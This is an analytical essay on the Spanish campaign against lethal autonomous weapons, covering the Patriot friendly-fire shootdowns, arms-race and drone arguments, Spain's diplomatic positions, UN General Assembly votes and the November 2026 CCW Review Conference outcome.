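Rodríguez Álvarez illustrates automation bias with the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. He says the shootdowns came three days apart, but the Los Angeles Times article he cites, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, puts the second "a week and a half" after the first. He also attributes the disaster to reliance on AI. The Patriot dates from the 1970s, and in the first case its computer applied classification rules that people had written, so "automation" is more accurate than "AI".

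The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the RAF inquiry's findings. An American battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. When no answer came, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

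The inquiry named eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq had. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded one of the codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

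American sources gave similar accounts. FlightGlobal, citing US Central Command, reported that the operators were newly trained and that the crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quoted an Army briefing, which found that control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft "have atrophied". According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The board also blamed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors.

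Automation bias was one cause among several. The crew trusted the machine too much, but they had been instructed to trust it and had little other information. The inquiry used the phrase "autonomous operation" to mean that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The phrase can mislead readers into thinking that the weapon chose its own target, but people made the decision to fire.

For this reason the case cannot show that unsupervised weapons would do worse, but it does show that having a person at the controls is not enough. Someone with one minute, one screen and orders to trust it adds very little. A supporter of automation could respond, correctly, that better software and a working identification signal would have saved the Tornado. Removing the crew would not have saved it, because the computer had already made the mistake. Operators may also have prevented other errors. A reporter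 who had travelled with Patriot units told CBS News that their computers displayed missiles that did not exist, leaving the crews to wonder which were real.

The Patriot's record also provides an argument against banning such systems. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says it destroyed all nine Iraqi missiles it engaged. Incoming missiles leave people almost no time to react, so some automation is hard to avoid. However, two of the Patriot's eleven targets were friendly aircraft, which matches the 18 per cent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. Because the Patriot looks for missiles and aircraft and its crew could refuse to fire, the coalition's proposed treaty would probably regulate it or leave it out. The case therefore supports the demand for meaningful human control better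 than it supports a complete ban.

In his 2019 chapter, Rodríguez Álvarez uses another accident that fits his fear of losing control more closely. In 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea near Java after a faulty sensor led its software to push the nose down. Unlike the Patriot crew, who went along with their system's mistake, the pilots tried to counter the software but could not regain control.

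### The arms race and the weapons already in use

Rodríguez Álvarez argues on strategic grounds that autonomous weapons will speed up wars until commanders can no longer control escalation. Submarines at great depth and hypersonic missiles are hard to communicate with, which gives armed forces a reason to let them act alone. Nobody can then be sure what will happen when two sides' systems meet. At best, he thinks, the great powers would deter one another and fight through proxies, which would harm civilians elsewhere. In his 2019 chapter, he notes that deterrence has so far prevented nuclear war, but that nothing guarantees it would work again.

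The joint writings offer little evidence of an arms race. The IDEES essay compares about 200 Chinese laboratory simulations of nuclear explosions between 2014 and 2018 with 50 American ones, but those figures concern nuclear weapons, not autonomous ones. The essay's remark that trading algorithms worsened the 2008 financial crisis is closer to the real worry, that automated systems can react to one another faster than anyone can step in.

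A government may answer that an arms race is a reason to build these weapons, since a country that holds back could face an enemy that has them. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez report that most powerful states say they want the weapons only for defence, and dismiss this as a pretext for building them first. They dismiss it too quickly, since the Patriot system is designed to shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. A treaty would address the fear of falling behind only if rivals joined and each could check that the others were complying, which is difficult when a banned weapon may differ from a permitted one only in its software.

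The campaigners have also exaggerated what was already in use. In 2018 Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez blamed a Saudi drone, which they called "a true LAWS", for the strike that killed dozens of children on a bus in Yemen that August. They described its range, its altitude and the laser-guided bombs it could carry, none of which makes a weapon autonomous. They cited no source for its part in the attack, and the claim needs one before it is repeated. Rodríguez Álvarez attributes his count of about 130 systems, which includes supervised weapons, to a 2018 census by the International Committee of the Red Cross, but gives no reference.

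Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists systems that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions, including the Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system on warships, the Patriot, and Harpy-type loitering munitions. The United States and other countries have had such weapons for decades. Their existence, along with the coalition's August 2026 statement that autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, makes it difficult to present a ban as purely preventive. States will want to know which of their existing weapons they would have to give up.

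Americans for Responsible Innovation instead proposes certifying these systems before the military signs a contract. It argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and that brittleness and opacity are faults of design, not of the operator. The Tornado inquiry supports this, since the crew could not have rewritten the computer's criteria in the minute they had. Certification would make such faults easier to find, but it would not satisfy anyone who objects to machines killing people under any circumstances.

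### Unequal harm

Rodríguez Álvarez calls Stop Killer Robots the first "intersectional" campaign in the peace movement, meaning that it looks at how different kinds of disadvantage combine. He expects autonomous weapons to be especially harmful to women, racialised people, indigenous communities and people with disabilities. The claim that it was the first is doubtful, since the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons already recognises their disproportionate effects on women and girls and on indigenous peoples.

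His reasoning extends the point about data, since a system trained on few examples of people like you is more likely to mistake you for something else. He gives no example for disability, but a weapon that identifies threats by movement might misclassify someone who walks with a crutch or cannot hear an order to stop. On race, Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) reports that 80 per cent of the people whom the London police's system wrongly flagged were black. That figure is a share of the errors and does not show how common they were among the more than three million people scanned in a year.

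Developers can reply that they will collect better data. That may well reduce the disparity, and a weapon that searches for the heat of a tank engine may never have had it. Unequal harm is a strong reason to distrust weapons that classify people, particularly when the people at risk have no say in testing. But it would not by itself justify banning a weapon that made equally few mistakes about everyone, so the campaigners have to return to their argument about dignity to make that case.

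### Small armed drones in private hands

Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez end their essay by warning about pocket-sized lethal drones that anyone might own, which they consider the most disturbing danger. They argue that diplomats in Geneva concentrate on large military systems, while the real threat is small weapons that pass from armies to private citizens. This emphasis appears to be mainly Martínez Quirante's, since she has also written a book on gun control and the 2019 chapter that develops the idea is hers alone.

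She fears that Americans will claim a right to armed drones under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, and that people elsewhere will copy them. She asks readers to imagine 300 million armed drones in place of the 300 million guns in the United States, where firearms kill about 30,000 people a year. A gun needs someone to pull the trigger, whereas a drone could attack while its owner is far away and might be too small for air defences to detect.

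The legal step is the weakest. The essay says the amendment lets citizens own any weapon they consider necessary, including automatic and military ones. But federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986, and Martínez-Quirante's own chapter cites a 2018 ruling that Massachusetts could ban assault weapons. An American court could uphold a ban on armed drones in the same way.

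The practical danger doesn't depend on the Second Amendment, because criminals and armed groups don't need a constitutional right. An earlier chapter of the 2019 book quotes the writer David Hambling as saying that smartphone technology lets anybody build a small drone for about $1,000. This makes the threat more believable and a treaty less able to stop it. A treaty could reduce the supply by keeping arms companies from mass-producing such weapons and selling them abroad. But cameras, motors and recognition software would still be on sale, so governments would also need criminal law, controls on explosives and ways to bring drones down.

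## Pressing Spain and the United Nations for a treaty

Rodríguez Álvarez wrote in 2022 that the Spanish campaigners kept in contact with political parties so that Spain would take a position in the international forums that discuss autonomous weapons. He did not name the parties or report any commitments from them, so it is hard to trace what these contacts achieved.

During the 2019–2023 legislature, the official bulletin of Spain's parliament, the Cortes Generales, published a passage fairly close to the campaign's aims. The passage favoured specific prohibitions and legal safeguards for lethal autonomous weapons, and would allow them only under control strict enough for a person to take over at any moment. This may not have been parliament's settled view, because the bulletin publishes proposals and committee reports as well as laws. The wording closely resembles a European Parliament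 resolution of January 2021, which is a more likely source than the campaigners in Barcelona.

In April 2024, Austria's parliament passed a motion, with the support of every party, urging the government to keep working for a binding treaty. A similar motion would be a realistic goal for campaigners in Madrid.

### Spain's position since 2018

In April 2018 the Spanish government said that it had no lethal autonomous weapons and did "not intend to develop or acquire them in the future". It also wanted "meaningful human control", the campaign's own phrase, over all lethal weapons with some autonomy. But Human Rights Watch recorded in a 2020 survey of national positions that Spain did not support a ban. The government argued that respect for the law of war already requires sufficient human control over every weapon.

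A statement of intent is easier for a government to accept than a treaty, even when the country neither has nor wants the weapon in question. A later government can drop the statement, and it did not put Spain at odds with France and the United Kingdom, which both opposed a treaty at the time.

Spain moved closer to the campaign in March 2023, when it joined 21 other Ibero-American governments in a communiqué at a summit in Santo Domingo, reproduced in the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomas letales* (2024). The leaders recognised a need to work together to negotiate a binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations, and promised closer cooperation with civil society and universities. The communiqué echoed a declaration by Latin American and Caribbean delegates a month earlier, so the initiative probably came more from Latin America than from Madrid.

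The same UN report contains a submission that Spain made alone in May 2024. In it, Spain favoured a "two-tier" approach of prohibitions and regulations but did not mention a treaty, so its text is compatible with both the American and the Ibero-American versions of that approach. The United States says it follows a two-tier approach in which the first tier consists of weapons that existing law already forbids and the second explains how to use other weapons lawfully, so neither requires new law. The Ibero-American governments want both tiers in a new binding instrument.

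Spain's later statements on military AI do not resolve the question of a treaty. Its submission to the UN, *La Inteligencia Artificial en el ámbito militar* (2025), described AI as a revolution for defence that brings great advances as well as challenges. In 2026 Spain hosted the third REAIM summit, a conference on the responsible military use of AI, in A Coruña. According to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Exteriores clausura en A Coruna el mayor debate mundial*, Spain emphasised human responsibility and control at all times, especially over the use of force. Campaigners can cite that principle to the government, but REAIM declarations are not binding.

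### Working in Geneva without a vote

Only states make decisions at the CCW, but UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered NGOs can attend its meetings on autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots (2018) explained in a briefing in Spanish. Campaigners can address the meetings, hold events beside the official sessions, give research to delegations and talk to diplomats between sessions. For years the coalition has also published lists of the states that support or oppose a treaty, which makes it harder for a government to be vague about its position.

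Rodríguez Álvarez and Martínez Quirante have described themselves as delegates to the CCW. In his 2022 history of the campaign, Rodríguez Álvarez writes about the large delegations it sent to Geneva but not about his own part in them, and he names no session he attended and no statement he delivered or signed. Crediting him with a particular speech or result would therefore be a guess.

Martínez Quirante's part is easier to establish. In November 2018 she delivered ICRAC's statement, in Spanish, to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties. The text published by ICRAC (2018) lists her as the only speaker. She began by welcoming a "general consensus" on keeping human control over the selection and elimination of targets. She then set out the legal, moral and security risks, and asked states not to give future technology "a blank check". She also warned that the controls that let a person double-check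 an attack may work like switches that someone can easily disconnect, a point that bears directly on what a treaty should contain.

There was less consensus than she suggested. A year later Russia called human control subjective and irrelevant to the talks, according to Human Rights Watch. The United States told the UN in 2024 that it does not use the term "meaningful human control" in its policies because a focus on control would confuse the real issues. Still, a delegate without a vote has some reason to overstate agreement, since governments may find it awkward to deny it publicly.

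### The 2022 appeal

Rodríguez Álvarez ended his 2022 article with an appeal in the coalition's name. He wrote that a treaty was still far off because the talks had been stuck for almost two years, and he blamed the United States, Russia and China for blocking them. He asked civil society to form alliances for a ban. He also warned against settling for rules on how the weapons are used, which he thought would mean accepting them.

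He was right about the United States and Russia, but China had not ruled out a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2019) lists it, with an asterisk, among the thirty countries calling for a prohibition. China wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development or production, and it proposed a definition so narrow that it excluded any weapon with a working off switch. Campaigners had good reason to distrust that offer.

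He also left out several governments. In March 2020 Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed eight that firmly opposed a new treaty: Australia, France, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey, the United States and the United Kingdom. France is the most important omission for a Spanish reader. People in Barcelona have little influence over the Russian or Chinese governments, but Spanish ministers regularly see their French colleagues at European Union meetings and could raise the subject there.

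The appeal is aimed at other organisations and contains no specific request to the Spanish government. Alliances are a sensible way to build pressure, but the allies also need to know what to ask for. He could have asked Spain, for example, to turn its 2018 statement into law or to call for a binding treaty in its own name.

His warning about rules deserves more attention because the coalition asks for rules alongside prohibitions. The best argument for his view is that regulation can make a weapon normal. Once armed forces have manuals, training courses and approved procedures for a weapon, they have a reason to keep buying it, and they can loosen the procedures in the next war. A complete ban is also easier to explain to the public, and it attaches a stigma to the weapon that a list of conditions does not. Events since 2022 have given his view some support. In November 2026 the United States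 proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, the kind of substitute he feared.

The coalition's approach would regulate whatever the treaty did not ban, so a narrow definition of autonomous weapons would do less damage than it would to a complete ban alone. Russia told the UN in 2024 that the definition should cover only fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than munitions, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. It also opposed urgent restrictions on existing highly automated systems. A complete ban with that definition would forbid almost nothing that armies now use. For example, it would not cover a small explosive aircraft that searches for tanks, because the aircraft is a munition and perhaps also because a soldier set its search area.

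Regulating a weapon does not always prevent a later ban. The CCW's parties adopted stricter rules on landmines in 1996, and governments and campaigners who thought the rules too weak secured a ban treaty the next year. Rodríguez Álvarez's warning is sound when voluntary guidelines take the place of a treaty, but much less convincing when a treaty sets binding limits and also prohibits the worst systems.

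In Spain, too, people outside the movement may be more comfortable with regulation. A month before the 2026 Review Conference, Yanes (2026) said in *La Inteligencia Artificial aplicada a las armas*, a report for the public broadcaster RTVE, that the use of AI in weapons was a real threat that "must be regulated".

### The General Assembly's resolutions

While the Geneva talks dragged on, supporters of a treaty raised the subject at the General Assembly in New York. Its First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

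After the committee's 164–5 vote, the full Assembly adopted the text in December 2023 as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states, international bodies, civil society, scientists and industry, and report on them. This gave campaigners a formal way to contribute, and ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots sent submissions. In its overview of the submissions, Stop Killer Robots (2024) hoped that states would heed the Secretary-General's call for action. He and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had already asked governments in October 2023 to conclude a treaty by 2026.

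The 2024 text set up informal consultations in New York for the following year. The committee passed it by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. In 2025 the committee went further and called on the CCW's parties to finish the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. It did so by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. Spain voted in favour in all three years. On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Review Conference, 163 states voted for a further text.

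None of these votes created a treaty or required states to negotiate one. Requesting a report commits a government to very little, which is why the United States could support the 2023 and 2024 texts while insisting that existing law was enough. Russia voted against the 2023 resolution but welcomed its adoption in the submission it sent in response. The totals show wide agreement that states should keep discussing autonomous weapons, but fewer states support binding rules than voted in favor of the resolutions.

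Rodríguez Álvarez's 2022 appeal predates all of these resolutions, so it was not a comment on them. The calls for states to act on the resolutions came from the coalition.

### What the 2026 Review Conference decided

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what should follow the experts' expiring mandate. By 19 November, 98 countries had expressed support for a treaty, according to observers of the talks cited in ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026). The observers were probably campaigners, since the same number appears in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

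The coalition had counted 22 countries in favour of a ban in early 2018 and 30 in 2019. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 98, because a state can support a binding instrument that regulates most autonomous weapons and bans only a few. Still, far more governments supported the broader demand than had supported a ban.

Drawing on accounts by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations held informal talks instead. Campaigners' access to the CCW evidently depends on the goodwill of states that may not want them there.

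The United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" but did not insist on a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted firmer rules but softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Spain does not appear on either side in the Reuters and AFP reports on the outcome.

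After four in the morning on 21 November, the parties agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the law of war and report back in 2028. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). He said the experts should work out which weapons the law of war forbids and which states can regulate.

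| | Experts' mandate to 2026 | Experts' mandate to 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Formulate a set of elements for an instrument | Elaborate an instrument |
| Legal force | Left open | Left open |
| How parties decide | Consensus | Consensus |

The change is a small step forward. The experts now have to prepare an instrument rather than just its elements, but the disagreement over binding rules remains, and any party can block the result in 2028. Thöni called the deal a significant achievement. According to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the deal "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its executive director said delaying a treaty put civilians at risk.

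The CCW decides by consensus, so one party can block a proposal that the other 127 support. If all 98 supporters were parties to the CCW, they made up 77 per cent of its 128 members, which would have been enough to win under a simple majority rule (65 votes) or a two-thirds rule (86 votes).

The consensus rule also affects how states bargain before any of them formally objects. Russia did not want new rules, so it would lose nothing if the talks ended without an agreement. Austria and Brazil had a reason to accept weaker wording because they wanted new rules. Under majority voting, opponents would be under pressure to compromise, because otherwise the majority could adopt a text they had no part in writing.

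### Where else states could negotiate

The CCW's one large advantage is still that the main military powers take part. In their 2024 submissions, the United States called the CCW's expert group the best chance of progress, and Russia said that moving the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Both have an interest in a forum where they hold a veto. But Argentina, which helped to propose a binding protocol, also considered the CCW suitable because the states that lead in the technology belong to it. A treaty without those states would not cover many of the most advanced weapons.

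The General Assembly could set up a negotiation that no single state can block. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, the Assembly adopted the text days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. An Assembly process could also cover the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces. Austria has argued that these weapons are likely to appear outside armed conflict, where human rights law matters as well as the law of war. The CCW's new mandate mentions only the law of war.

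A treaty might not start with all 163 of those votes. A few weeks after that vote, only 98 states backed a binding instrument in Geneva. The Assembly has more members than the CCW, which explains some of the gap, but some governments that support a resolution would probably hesitate over a treaty.

States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. Reuters reported after the conference that some observers and former military officers wanted governments to consider leaving the current framework. A group of willing states could move quickly and write stronger rules because it would not have to satisfy the countries most opposed to them, but those countries would probably stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since 2022.

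Spain's record on cluster munitions gives its campaigners some reason for hope. Spain took part throughout the Oslo Process, the negotiations that produced the 2008 ban. During that time its position "evolved significantly" towards a ban on all such weapons, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Less than two months after states adopted the treaty in Dublin, and before it took effect, Spain declared a moratorium on using, producing and transferring cluster munitions. However, the government changed its position during negotiations with a clear goal, and no such negotiations on autonomous weapons exist yet.

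The Assembly looks like the better alternative if the experts fail in 2028. It would keep the process open to every UN member, and opponents would find it harder to dismiss the result as the work of a small group of states. Supporters could prepare now by asking governments that voted for the resolutions whether they would also vote to negotiate a treaty. Spain should be among the first they ask, since it has already endorsed a binding instrument with its Ibero-American partners.
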